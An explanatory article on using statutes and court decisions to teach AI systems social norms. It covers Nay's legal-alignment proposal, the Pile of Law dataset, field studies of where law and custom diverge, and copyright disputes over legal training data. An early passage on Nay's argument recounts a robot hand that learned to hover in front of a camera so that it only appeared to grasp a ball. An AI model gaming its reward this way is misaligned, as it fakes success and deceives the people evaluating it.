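# Training AI systems on statutes and court decisions to teach them social norms

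## What legal text contains and why it is proposed as training data

Some computer scientists and lawyers propose training AI systems on legal text, mainly statutes, regulations and court decisions, to teach them social norms. Legislatures, agencies and judges have been producing this material for centuries, and much of it is public. It contains codified norms, which are rules of conduct that someone with legal authority has written down. Court decisions also record how judges applied those rules to particular people and events. People also follow informal norms, which they enforce among themselves without legal sanction.

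Supporters hope that a language model, a program that produces text by predicting words, could learn norms from a large collection of legal texts prepared for machine processing (a legal corpus). For example, it might learn when to withhold a person's name or whether a hospital may share a medical record. Supporters' aims range from better rules for cleaning training data to making law the main guide for how AI systems behave.

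### One norm in three kinds of text

In a hypothetical example, a legislature passes a statute that states a norm in one general sentence, that a health provider shall not disclose a patient's record without the patient's consent. The health ministry then issues a regulation, a more detailed rule made under powers the legislature has given it. The regulation defines "record" to include appointment lists, requires written consent, and exempts disclosures to another doctor treating the same patient. Some years later, a clinic's receptionist confirms to a caller, who is the patient's employer, that the patient came in on Tuesday. The patient sues, and a judge must decide whether confirming an appointment amounts to disclosing a record. The judge's decision may run to twenty pages without stating the norm as clearly as the statute does, so readers have to infer it from the judge's reasoning about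 the phone call.

A lawyer would divide that decision into facts, reasons, holding and outcome. The facts are the call, the caller and the missing consent. The reasons are the judge's explanation that appointment lists fall under the ministry's definition and that reading from a list reveals its contents just as handing it over would. The holding settles the legal question and can bind later courts. Here, it is that confirming an appointment to an employer without written consent is a disclosure. The outcome is who wins and what they get, which does not always show whether the conduct was allowed. If the patient had filed her claim a month too late, she would have lost even though the clinic had broken the rule, and a model trained only on who won would learn that the call was allowed. Many published decisions also carry headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points written by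 a publisher or court reporter rather than the judge.

How much a court ruling affects people outside the case depends on the legal system. In common-law systems, such as those of England, Australia and the United States, precedent is a main source of law. Lower courts must follow the holdings of the courts above them, and judges developed much of the law of contract and negligence case by case, without statutes. Lawyers call these decisions and the reasons given for them case law. In civil-law systems, such as those of France, Germany and Japan, codes and statutes are the main source, and judges usually treat earlier decisions as persuasive but not binding. The difference is one of degree, since American legislatures also pass many statutes and German judges seldom depart from a settled line of rulings by their highest courts. It still affects what a training corpus needs to contain, because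 a collection of statutes alone would leave out much of English law but less of French law.

Developers can train a model on any of this material in several ways. In pretraining, the model predicts missing or following words in a very large body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Continued pretraining repeats this process on text from one field, such as law. A model trained this way on the clinic judgment would learn to continue sentences as judges do, and any norm it acquired would be a by-product. Fine-tuning uses examples that pair an input with the desired answer, such as a description of the telephone call with the label "unlawful disclosure". In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training process adjusts it towards answers that a person, a program or another model rewards.

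### Nay's proposal

In *Law Informs Code* (2023, first posted in 2022), John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's center for legal informatics, makes an unusually broad case for training AI systems on legal text. He begins by noting that nobody can write down how desirable every action would be in every situation. Designers therefore reward a stand-in for what they want, and systems find ways to earn the reward without doing the job. In one experiment he recounts, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball, with a human evaluator supplying the reward. The hand learned to hover between the evaluator's camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. Writing explicit rules does not help much either. Nay cites a study in which 52 programmers each automated the enforcement of simple speed limits. When the researchers ran the programs on the same driving data, the number and type of tickets varied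 significantly from one program to the next.

Nay argues that lawmakers face the same difficulty and have long experience of dealing with it. The people who draft a contract or a statute cannot foresee every case, so they combine rules, such as a limit of 60 miles per hour, with standards, such as a duty to act reasonably. Courts work out what a standard requires as disputes arise, and many of those disputes produce a decision that applies the standard to particular facts and explains why. Nay therefore sees law as a record of publicly made values and of what they meant in practice, both of which a machine-learning engineer can turn into training signals. He wants the AI system to use law as information about what people expect. His proposal does not rely on the threat of punishment, and he insists that making new law should remain a human task.

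His most concrete illustration is a system that converts court opinions into sequences of states, actions and rewards, the format that reinforcement learning uses. The example concerns M&T Bank, which ran a retirement plan for its employees:

| Situation (state) | What the bank did (action) | Label (reward) |
|---|---|---|
| The bank sponsors the plan, and a committee of the bank administers it | Appointed or removed members of the committee | Unsure |
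| The plan offers between 23 and 34 investment options | Added six of its own expensive, poorly performing funds after buying another company | Negative |

Nay suggests that an agent trained on many such sequences might learn to behave as a law-abiding fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to put another person's interests first. His example illustrates a possible training format, but it is not yet evidence that the training would work.

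The conversion also replaces the judge's reasons with a single label, so the agent would have to infer whether the trouble lay in the fees, the performance or the bank's interest in selling its own products. In addition, "expensive, poor-performing" may be an allegation rather than a finding. The example refers to a "putative" class, meaning a group of claimants on whose behalf somebody has proposed to sue. At that stage of American litigation, judges often assume that the claimants' version of events is true in order to decide whether the case may go on.

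Nay accepts that lawyers' time is too expensive for them to label enough cases by hand to train a large model. He would use expert labels mainly to check models, and would have software convert most of the decisions while people verify samples. He also suggests that lawyers, of whom the United States has more than 1.3 million, could judge models' answers directly to provide the reward in reinforcement learning.

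### Facts about the world and the application of rules

Nay proposes that developers ask what they want a model to learn from texts before choosing them. A model can learn facts about the world, such as that people in the United States drive on the right. It can also learn to apply rules, which Nay counts as legal reasoning. For example, it could use a driving statute to work out whether a driver broke the law in a set of events that nobody has described before.

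Nay regards statutes as more useful for teaching a model world knowledge and expressions of value. When legislators ban using a mobile phone while driving, for example, they show that they think it is dangerous. Case law is where a model could learn to get from a general directive to a specific result. Some details in a decision are not worth learning, and his example is the defendant's middle name, which follows from no rule and doesn't help predict anything.

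The distinction matters when somebody claims that a model has learned a norm. In the clinic example, a model could complete the sentence "a health provider shall not disclose" and still fail to apply the rule to the employer's telephone call. Recalling the rule is a kind of knowledge about the world, namely that the rule exists. To show that the model can apply the rule, a tester has to present facts that were not in the training text.

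### Why law and not some other source of norms

Developers can also find norms by surveying the public, paying people to label situations as right or wrong, or writing down principles themselves. The main argument for preferring law is its legitimacy. Nay points out that legislators who misjudge public opinion risk their seats, that courts resolve disputes over what a rule means, and that a legislature can amend the rule when views change. By contrast, a survey begins to go out of date at once, and a company's list of principles binds nobody who did not write it. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, add that lawmaking in a democracy is at least designed to be open to public participation, while the decisions that shape commercial AI systems are often opaque. Proponents concede most of the argument's limits. It applies only to democracies under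 the rule of law, and Nay himself calls law partly a reflection of "historically contingent political power". It also concerns the legal system as a whole, so it gives no assurance that any one document in a corpus, such as a judgment from 1890, expresses what people now accept.

### The Pile of Law

Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) released *Pile of Law*, a dataset of about 256 gigabytes compiled from 35 sources. The text is in English and mainly from the United States, a focus they attribute to their own expertise and the data available to them. It includes court opinions and filings, statutes, regulations, agency publications, contracts, legislative records and law school casebooks. Some material comes from outside the United States, such as European Parliament debates.

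Only some of this is law in the strict sense. A filing is one side's argument, and the other side may have won. A contract binds only the people who signed it, and a speech in a legislature has no legal force. All of these documents are useful for learning how lawyers write, but a developer who wants codified norms would have to know which ones carry authority. Training by plain next-word prediction does not distinguish between them.

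The Stanford team wanted to create a resource for pretraining legal models, which they hoped would widen access to justice, but they were mainly interested in how to clean training data. As a first attempt at a legal model, they trained one the size of BERT-large, a 2018 Google design that is tiny by present standards. It did about as well on their tests as smaller models that others had trained on narrower legal text. None of the five well-known pretraining datasets they compared, including the one for OpenAI's GPT-3, had been filtered for private information, and filtering for offensive content ranged from a word list to nothing. Courts and agencies face much the same problem whenever they publish documents about real people, and they have worked out rules for it, which is why the team wrote that there is "no need to reinvent law".

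That claim is narrower than Nay's. Henderson and colleagues were writing about what to leave out of a dataset, and they recommended legal rules as minimum standards while expressly declining to call them optimal. They also ran small experiments to see whether a model could learn such rules from the corpus itself, for instance when to replace a person's name with a pseudonym, and reported some success.

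Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had been developing a proposal he calls law-following AI, assessed those experiments in *Pile of Law and Law-Following AI*. A law-following system would rigorously comply with a defined body of law as if that law applied to it as it does to a human. He had predicted that models would behave better in some respects after training on legal data, and he found the results encouraging. But he described what the models had done as "a very weak form of legal rule-learning". They had picked up statistical trends that the law had produced in the documents. A law-following system would need far more data about both facts and law, and would have to analyse the legal consequences of an action explicitly. Engineers would then have to build that analysis into systems that act, so that it constrained what they did. His judgment seems right, and it carries more weight because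 he was sympathetic to the approach. A model can learn that certain kinds of case tend to have initials in place of names without representing any rule about who deserves protection, or why.

### From core framework to lower bound

By 2026 this work was known as legal alignment, and Kolt and colleagues had surveyed it. They divide it into three lines of research. The one closest to Nay's store of values uses the content of legal rules as the target for an AI system's behaviour. For example, a system marketing a product would make no fraudulent claims, whether or not the law of fraud formally applies to software. Another line applies lawyers' methods of interpretation to the written principles that AI companies give their models. The third borrows legal structures, such as the duties an employee owes an employer.

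The survey also shows that pretraining datasets already contain extensive collections of case law, legislation, patents and legal treatises. The open questions are therefore how much of the norms in these texts a model retains, and whether more deliberate training would improve on that.

In their survey, Kolt and colleagues give law a smaller role than Nay did. He wanted law to be the core framework for aligning AI with society, with ethics as a secondary effort. They call legal alignment a "critical lower bound", a minimum that other methods should supplement, and they deny that it could replace regulation of the companies that build AI. The survey's seventeen authors include Henderson and O'Keefe, who favour the approach, so it is not an independent assessment. They note that most existing tests examine how well a system performs legal tasks, such as interpreting a contract or passing a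 bar exam. Few examine whether a system keeps to the law while doing something else, such as writing an advertisement.

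## Which social norms legal text contains and which it leaves out

A developer who wants a model to learn a norm from legal text should first check whether the text contains it. Legislatures make rules where they think public authority is needed, and judges decide the disputes that people bring to them. Neither has much reason to write down norms such as how to treat a friend who arrives late for dinner. Kolt and colleagues accept that law will be an incomplete guide to action in some situations.

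### Four relations between law and custom

An informal norm, or custom, can agree with the law of a place, go beyond it, fall short of it or contradict it.

| Relation | Example | What a model would find in legal text |
|---|---|---|
| Law and custom both require the conduct | Paying for goods taken from a shop | The rule and many applications of it |
| Custom requires it and law does not | Keeping a promise to help a friend move house; rescuing a stranger where no legal duty exists | Little, or a decision that dismisses the claim |
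| Law requires it and people widely ignore the rule | Waiting for the green light at an empty crossing | The rule, but little sign that people ignore it |
| Law and custom conflict | A factory cancels an order it no longer needs, which is a breach of contract that its suppliers accept as normal | The legal rule, and the custom only if somebody proves it in court |

A norm can appear in one country's legal text and be missing from another's. French and German criminal law punish people who could safely have helped a stranger in danger and did not, while English law imposes no general duty to rescue. People in all three countries would probably still think badly of someone who watched a child drown without trying to help.

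People break the law in both of the last two rows, but the rows differ in what other people think of the conduct. Few people admire a pedestrian for crossing on red, and a model's advice to wait is at worst fussy. But a model that advised a supplier to enforce every cancelled order would be recommending what the supplier's customers regard as bad behaviour.

### Business contracts in Wisconsin

Manufacturers have lawyers and written agreements, and *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) examines how closely they follow contract law. Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, asking how carefully firms planned their dealings and what they did when something went wrong. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin.

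Under contract law, a buyer who ordered 1,000 items and then refused them owed the seller its expenses so far plus its expected profit. All ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and to pay only for major expenses, such as scrapped steel. All 17 sales staff he asked said they often had to accept cancellations. One, whose firm made paper, said "You can't ask a man to eat paper" when he has no use for it. A lawyer said his clients objected when he called a cancellation a breach of contract, because they did not think it was wrong.

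Firms also relied on promises that a court would probably not have enforced. In Wisconsin at the time, these included contracts to supply whatever quantity a customer turned out to need. Seven interviewees said their firms regularly used such contracts there, and none thought the lack of legal backing made any difference.

Macaulay found that firms mostly kept their word because they wanted to do business with each other again. Salesmen and purchasing agents had often known each other for years, and some buyers sent their suppliers report cards. He asked 12 purchasing agents and 10 sales managers about lawsuits, and none had ever been involved in a contract case that went through trial.

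Macaulay called these findings preliminary. He did not draw a random sample, and 17 of the companies made machinery while none made food or textiles. He also found that firms planned unusual deals with great care. For example, more than 100 lawyers worked on the 400-page contract for the sale of the Empire State Building. The study is more than sixty years old. It is good evidence that contract law and business practice differed, but it cannot show how far across American industry.

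A model trained on contract judgments would learn that cancelling an order is a breach, which is correct as law but a poor guide to what these suppliers expected. Some business customs do get into judgments, because American courts can use the customs of a trade to interpret a contract, but only if somebody sues and proves the custom.

### Cattle in Shasta County

Robert Ellickson, then a law professor at Stanford, found an even wider gap in rural California. *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) begins with a famous example by the economist Ronald Coase, in which a rancher and a farmer bargain over damage by straying cattle. Both know the law and start from it.

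Ellickson chose Shasta County because the law on stray cattle differed from one area to the next. Most of the countryside was "open range", where a cattle owner did not have to pay for damage if his animals strayed by accident onto unfenced land. Since 1945 the county's elected supervisors had been able to "close the range" in particular areas, and had done so dozens of times. In closed range, an owner had to pay even if he had not been careless.

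He carried out 73 interviews, most of them in the summer of 1982. He spoke to 28 landowners, some inside a closed-range area and some outside it, and to judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and officials who might deal with stray cattle. He also searched court records and compared aerial photographs taken before and after the closure to see whether land use had changed.

Most ranchers believed that an owner should keep his animals off a neighbour's grass, whether the range was open or closed. One compared free grazing to sitting down uninvited at another family's dinner. By custom, the neighbour was also supposed to telephone the owner, help round up the animals and put up with minor damage. Ranchers sometimes fed another person's animal for months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100. They almost never asked for the money, even when they knew they had a legal right to it.

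Neighbours kept rough mental accounts of favours and losses. One man lost six or seven tons of hay to a neighbour's cattle and turned down the offer to replace it, partly because he preferred to have the neighbour in his debt.

If an owner kept letting his cattle stray, people gossiped about him, and some went on to make threats. Six landowners told Ellickson without hesitation that they had threatened to kill a trespassing animal, and he learned of two people who had shot cattle. Killing them is a crime in California, but victims of repeated trespasses felt justified in doing it, particularly if they had given a warning. They disapproved of going to court, although the law allowed it. In most years nobody in the county sued over trespassing livestock.

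Ellickson asked 25 landowners which kind of range they lived in, and 21 knew. Yet he found no dispute in which the kind of range affected how residents settled it. A model trained on the county's ordinances would learn a distinction that residents knew about but did not use to settle disputes.

Ellickson's explanation is that law takes time and money to learn and enforce, while neighbours can influence each other with less of both. They share water supplies, repair fences together and staff the same volunteer fire department, and expect to keep doing so for years. The buyers and sellers Macaulay studied were in a similar position. Legal text is therefore probably a better guide to what strangers owe each other than to what neighbours or regular business partners expect of each other.

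Ellickson acknowledges that the interviews covered a small, non-random sample of landowners, which leaned towards older, long-settled residents active in local affairs. They may have exaggerated how neighbourly everyone was, although the court records support their claim that lawsuits were rare.

The law still played some part. One supervisor used to tell ranchers to put pressure on a careless owner or risk the closure of the range. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of the book that Ellickson developed from this work, notes that he sometimes suggests law affects informal arrangements. *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, Karsten's historical study of similar disputes in lands settled from Britain, criticises both Coase and Ellickson for modelling people as rational economic actors. That criticism concerns why neighbours behave as they do. Whatever their reasons, a statute that frees an owner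 from paying does not contain the ranchers' rule that he should control his cattle anyway.

### How "reasonable" brings custom into judgments

Defenders of legal text can fairly reply that open standards such as "reasonable", "negligent" and "good faith" leave room for custom. *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) describes the philosopher John Gardner's view that such a standard is meant to pass the question from law to considerations outside it.

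Suppose a rancher leaves a gate open beside a school and his bull injures a child. If no statute covers gates beside schools, the court has to decide whether he took reasonable care. It may hear evidence about what other ranchers do with their gates, and the judge may describe that practice in the decision. A model trained on thousands of negligence decisions could learn a lot about how people expect each other to handle gates, ladders and wet floors.

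How much custom enters in this way depends on what "reasonable" means, and lawyers disagree about that. On an economic view, reasonable care means taking the precautions that are worth their cost. The Hand formula, which takes its name from the American judge Learned Hand, treats a person as careless if he skips a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an injury without it and L is the size of the loss. If a $50 latch would remove a 1 in 100 chance of a $20,000 injury, the expected loss is $200, so leaving it off is careless even if no other rancher has one. Judgments that followed this formula strictly would teach a model to compare costs and risks, and custom would not matter.

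Other theorists connect reasonableness with what a community does or believes. American courts give custom some weight but do not treat it as decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, a federal appeals court accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but added that a whole trade might be too slow to adopt new equipment.

In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, the legal scholar Kevin Tobia (2018) ran three experiments comparing ordinary people's judgments of the average, the ideal and the reasonable amount of something. Participants put the average delay before a criminal trial at 17 weeks, the ideal at seven and the reasonable at ten. For the time allowed to return a product, the average was four weeks, the ideal six and the reasonable five. In both cases the reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal,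 and Tobia found the same pattern for loan interest rates and lawyers' fees, among other things. The average and the ideal together predicted what people called reasonable better than either did alone.

*The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) compared the economic account of reasonableness with the customary one and found that laypeople paid more attention to what others tend to do than to what would be most efficient. *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* (Tobia, 2026) reviewed such research and concluded that people mix descriptive norms, about what others do, with prescriptive norms, about what they ought to do.

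Nearly all the earlier experiments had used English speakers in the United States, so Tobia and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 2,351 people in ten countries, including Brazil, India, Lithuania and Germany. They report a subtle common core across languages, legal systems and levels of legal expertise. People in the ten countries may still have different norms. Germans and Brazilians might both place a reasonable delay between the average and the ideal, but disagree about how many weeks that is because they are used to different courts.

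These experiments partly support the defenders' reply. "Reasonable" reflects custom, but it also reflects views about what people ought to do, and the two are hard to separate afterwards. The reasonable figure lies 70 per cent of the way from the average to the ideal in the trial example, and halfway in the product example. A model that reads that a ten-week delay was reasonable cannot infer that people think 17 weeks is normal.

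Much of the custom also never gets written down. In American negligence trials, juries often decide what was reasonable, usually without explaining their verdicts. Hindsight can also distort their verdicts, since negligence cases are about decisions that caused harm, and people tend to judge a decision less reasonable once they know it did.

The most serious limit is that a court considers what was reasonable only when a legal rule requires it. If the law imposes no duty to rescue, the judge has no reason to ask what a reasonable bystander would have done. In open range, a neighbour with an unfenced garden has no legal claim when cattle wander in by accident, so the ranchers' view that the cattle's owner should have controlled them does not come up in court.

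Legal text can also leave out a custom when the legal rule is definite. Ellickson mentions a fruit grower in a California county other than Shasta who was convicted of maliciously maiming animals after he shot livestock in his unfenced orchard without warning their owner. A model could learn from that decision that the shooting was a crime, but it would not learn that some landowners in Shasta County thought it justified to shoot an animal after warning its owner.

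### Everyday norms written by annotators

Some researchers have paid people to write down or label everyday norms, and three of the resulting datasets show the kind of material that legal text lacks. Social Chemistry 101, from 2020, contains about 292,000 rules of thumb, such as that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. Annotators also recorded how much social pressure they expected behind a rule and whether they assumed the conduct was legal. ETHICS, from the same year, contains short scenarios with moral labels, some about everyday conduct and others about justice, duties, virtues and well-being. NormBank, from 2023, contains about 155,000 norms, each tied to a particular setting and role, such as a customer in a restaurant.

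For example, legal text is more likely to cover some norms about noise than others. American law treats an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public as a public nuisance, and one question in Tobia's experiments was how many loud events a year would be reasonable on a football field in a residential neighbourhood. A court could easily hear a dispute about the football field, but it is much less likely to hear one about a single use of a blender. An annotator can write a rule about the blender in a few seconds.

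But a judge, unlike most annotators, has heard evidence from both sides, has to give reasons and has authority to settle the matter. Annotators speak only for themselves, and their labels for legality record what they assume the law to be. Such assumptions can be wrong. Ranchers in Shasta County thought that an owner in open range never had to pay for trespassing cattle, but he did have to pay if he drove them onto the land deliberately or if they broke through a fence that met the legal standard.

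A model that has learned from both kinds of material might confuse what is lawful with what people think is right. One way to check is to ask it two separate questions about the same facts. For example, if cattle stray by accident into an unfenced garden in open range, does the law require the owner to pay, and would the neighbours expect him to put things right? In Shasta County, the law did not require him to pay, but the neighbours did expect him to put things right. The test needs cases like this, where law and custom differ, because when they agree, a model that treats the two questions as one would still get both answers right.

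Kolt and colleagues list the choices a developer must make when aligning an AI system with legal rules, including the jurisdiction, the areas of law and the method of interpretation. Their list does not include whether people actually follow the rules. That is understandable if law is only meant to set a minimum for the system's behaviour, but a developer who wants to teach social norms needs this information.

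### Checking a corpus for the norms you want

A developer can do this check before any training, in three steps.

1. **List the target norms.** Write each one as a sentence about who should do what, and when. "Be a good neighbour" is too vague to search for. "An owner whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's land should fetch them within a day or two" is specific enough, and it also shows which facts matter. Include any exceptions that you already know about.

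2. **Search the corpus for each norm.** Use lawyers' vocabulary as well as ordinary words. "Estray" and "lawful fence" are central terms in California's law on straying cattle, but ranchers in Shasta County did not use them in everyday speech, so a search in the ranchers' own words could miss the statute. For open standards, search for the facts, such as an open gate or an escaped bull, because "reasonable" on its own will return far too many documents. Then read a sample of the results. Record whether a statute states the norm, whether a court applied it in a holding, or whether a judge or one of the parties only mentioned it.

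3. **Mark the norms that need another source.** This includes norms that the search did not find, and also legal rules that people may be ignoring, since a statute gives no information about how many people obey it. Interviews or surveys in the community concerned can fill some of these gaps, as can annotators who live there. If law and custom turn out to conflict, more data will not settle which of them the model should follow. The developer has to choose and should write down the reason. For stray cattle, a sensible choice would be to teach the model that shooting them is a crime, and to include the local custom only as information about what an angry neighbour might do.

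## Obtaining statutes and judgments: copyright, licences and access

In the United States, nobody holds copyright in the text of a statute or judgment. But the available copies often come from publishers who have added their own material, or from websites that restrict what visitors may do with the documents.

### The layers of a published American decision

Suppose an American appeal court had decided the case about the clinic's receptionist, and a developer found the decision on Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal-research service. The judge's opinion would appear there alongside several additions. If the case interpreted a statute, a summary of the decision would probably also appear in an annotated code, an edition of the statutes with notes on the decisions about each section.

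| Layer | Who produces it | May a developer copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| The opinion | The judge | Yes |
| Headnotes | The publisher's editors | Not safely without a licence |
| Classification numbers (Westlaw's Key Numbers) | The publisher | Unsettled: a trial judge found the system original in 2025, and the appeal court did not rule on it |
| Page numbers of the printed volume | The publisher's typesetting | Probably |
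| Annotations in a code | A publisher or a state | Yes if the state's legislature is legally their author, otherwise not safely |

Anyone may copy the opinion itself because American judges cannot claim copyright in what they write as judges, a rule the Supreme Court settled in the nineteenth century. Copyright in the other layers depends mostly on originality. In *Feist* (1991), the Supreme Court held that copyright requires a small amount of creativity and that hard work alone is not enough. Page numbers are a by-product of typesetting, so a federal appeals court in New York held in 1998 that a rival could copy West's. Another appeals court had favoured West in 1986, but that was before *Feist*.

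Headnotes need more thought. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, described the instructions that Westlaw's editors follow. They should keep a headnote to 800 characters where possible, include only the essential facts and generally follow the court's language, while giving enough context for someone who has not read the opinion. Headnotes would therefore be very convenient for teaching a model norms. In the clinic case, the headnote might state in two lines a conclusion that the judge took twenty pages to reach.

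### Official annotations in Georgia

Georgia's official code contains the state's statutes together with annotations that summarise court decisions and other material. A division of the publisher LexisNexis drafted the annotations under a contract with the state's Code Revision Commission, most of whose members were legislators. The contract gave any copyright to the state. Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that puts legal documents online, scanned and posted the whole code, and the commission sued on the state's behalf.

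In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the state. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that judges and legislators cannot be considered authors, for copyright purposes, of works they create in the course of their official duties. A court must therefore ask who the author is and whether the work was part of those duties. The commission was legally the author, it acted as an arm of the legislature, and preparing the annotations was part of its legislative work. The annotations therefore could not be copyrighted, even though they had no legal force.

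Justice Thomas dissented, partly because the annotations were not law, and pointed out that more than twenty other states had similar arrangements. The ruling does not cover notes that a company writes independently. Two annotations can therefore summarise the same case in nearly the same words but differ in legal status, and a developer can tell them apart only by finding out who commissioned them.

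### Thomson Reuters v. Ross: headnotes as training data

The start-up Ross Intelligence built a search engine for American case law. A lawyer could type a question in plain language, and the system returned passages from about ten million opinions. To train it, Ross needed legal questions paired with good and bad answers. It asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to use Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

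Ross then hired a contractor, LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memos. Each contained a question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Someone teaching norms to a model might well build similar data, pairing a rule with passages that do or do not apply it.

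Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in 2020. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, first left most of the case to a jury, then changed his mind in February 2025. The real headnotes were under seal, so Bibas used an invented example in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2025) to show how the memo writers had turned headnotes into training questions. He slightly shortened a sentence about originality from *Feist* to make a headnote, then put "Does" in front of it to make a question. The question's wording was closer to the headnote than to the *Feist* opinion. Bibas compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the opinions, one at a time, and found copying so obvious in 2,243 that no reasonable jury could disagree.

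He also compared an editor to a sculptor, who makes something original by choosing what to cut from a block of marble. On that view, even a headnote that quotes the judge word for word is original, because the editor chose which words to quote. But Bibas did not rule that Ross had infringed any verbatim headnotes, and the 2,243 headnotes that went to the appeal court differed in wording from the opinions. It therefore remains uncertain whether a publisher can hold copyright in a quotation it selects from a judge's opinion.

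Ross's main defence was fair use, the American rule that excuses some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. According to Lerner David's *AI Training Held To Constitute Copyright Infringement* (2025), Bibas gave most weight to the market, since Ross meant to build a substitute for Westlaw. He also found that Ross's use of the headnotes was commercial and not transformative, meaning not different enough from their original use. The judge counted in Ross's favour that the headnotes were not very creative and that Ross's customers never saw them.

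The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld the result on 29 September 2026. It was the first federal appeal court to rule on fair use in AI training. The judges agreed with Bibas on purpose and market, but also counted the amount taken against Ross, because it had copied each headnote in full. National Law Review's *Westlaw Headnotes Meet AI Training* explains that Ross had cited cases in which programmers copied software to reach parts that copyright does not protect. The judges replied that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." They said those programmers had no other way to reach the unprotected parts, whereas Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions.

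Their reasoning on the market is easier to dispute. They counted the harm to Westlaw's subscriptions and also the loss of a growing market in licences to train AI on headnotes, although Thomson Reuters had chosen not to sell any. This is somewhat circular, because nobody needs a licence for a fair use. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* leaves open whether such a loss would count against a highly transformative use.

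Critics also attacked the ruling that headnotes qualify for copyright at all. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect the expression of an idea that can be expressed in only one or a few ways. The appeal judges held that editors could word a headnote differently. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says the court got merger wrong. Before the ruling, three law professors had argued in a brief that headnotes consist entirely of facts about opinions, according to Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing*. Westlaw's instructions support the critics somewhat, since an editor who must follow the court's language within 800 characters has limited choice of wording. But the threshold for originality is extremely low, and if there had been only one way to word each point, the training questions could hardly have resembled the headnotes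 more than they resembled the opinions.

Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Schliep, 2026, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court declined on 2 December (Moreno, 2026, *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal*). Ross, which no longer operates, could still petition the Supreme Court. Otherwise the case goes back to Delaware for trial on damages and on the remaining claims, including those over thousands of other headnotes.

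The appeal judges expressly distinguished Ross's search engine from generative AI because the search engine could not produce new text. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) shows that trial courts have treated language models more favourably. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a California judge held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated ones was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge found for the developer on the evidence before him, but warned that a flood of AI-written text could harm the market for the originals.

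A developer who wants a language model to learn norms would thus have a better defence than Ross had, especially if the model does not compete with Westlaw. But the developer could use the free opinions instead, as Ross could have, so copying headnotes would mean taking a legal risk to save effort. The summary at the head of each US Supreme Court decision is safer to use, because a federal employee writes it. For other courts, a developer can pay people to write new summaries from the opinions. The developer should check that the writers do not copy headnotes, since Ross did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for its contractors' copying.

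### Technical standards that become law

Legislatures and agencies often adopt standards written by private bodies. A building regulation may require a staircase to comply with a particular edition of a named standard, which specifies the height of the handrail. Anyone who downloads the regulation gets the standard's title and date but not the handrail rule. The bodies that write standards claim copyright in them and sell them to fund the work.

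American courts have increasingly sided with people who republish standards adopted into law, though on different grounds. In 2002 a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that once towns had enacted a model building code, copyright no longer protected it as law. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled more narrowly that Public.Resource.Org's free posting of adopted standards was fair use.

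UpCodes, a company that publishes building codes online, has tested how far this applies to a business. ASTM, a standards organisation, sued it in Pennsylvania, and in 2024 the trial judge refused to order UpCodes to take the standards down while the case continued. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP, 2025) supported UpCodes on appeal, arguing that journalists need to read and republish binding law. The Third Circuit ruled unanimously on 7 April 2026. Two months later, Ross's lawyer cited that ruling as grounds for an immediate win on fair use, according to a Third Circuit (2026) transcript.

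It did not succeed for Ross, but the two cases differ on necessity. A builder has to follow the exact wording of an adopted standard, while Ross could get the law from the opinions without using the headnotes. A ruling that a website may post a standard for people to read is encouraging for developers, but it does not settle whether a company may train on that standard. It also does not cover standards that no government has adopted, or later editions of adopted standards.

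The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2024 that the public was entitled to see four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. The case concerned access to documents, and the court did not declare the standards free of copyright.

### Barriers that remain when the text is free

American federal courts keep their case files in an online system called PACER. It charges 10 cents a page, up to $3 for most documents, and waives the fees of anyone who owes $30 or less in a quarter. Judges' opinions are free, but users pay for complaints, briefs and many routine orders. Nobody needs permission to read these filings, but a million of them at ten pages each would cost $1 million.

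Other sites are free to use but forbid bulk copying. CanLII, a non-profit founded by Canada's law societies, gives the public free access to Canadian statutes and decisions. In November 2024 it sued Caseway, which sells an AI legal assistant, for breach of its terms of use and copyright infringement. According to Mondaq's *CanLII And Caseway Reportedly Settle AI Copyright Dispute*, CanLII claimed that Caseway had systematically copied 3.5 million records, more than 120 gigabytes of data. Caseway's founder replied that his company used only the court decisions, which are public record, and none of CanLII's data or enhancements, according to BetaKit's *CanLII and Caseway AI reportedly moving towards settlement in copyright dispute*.

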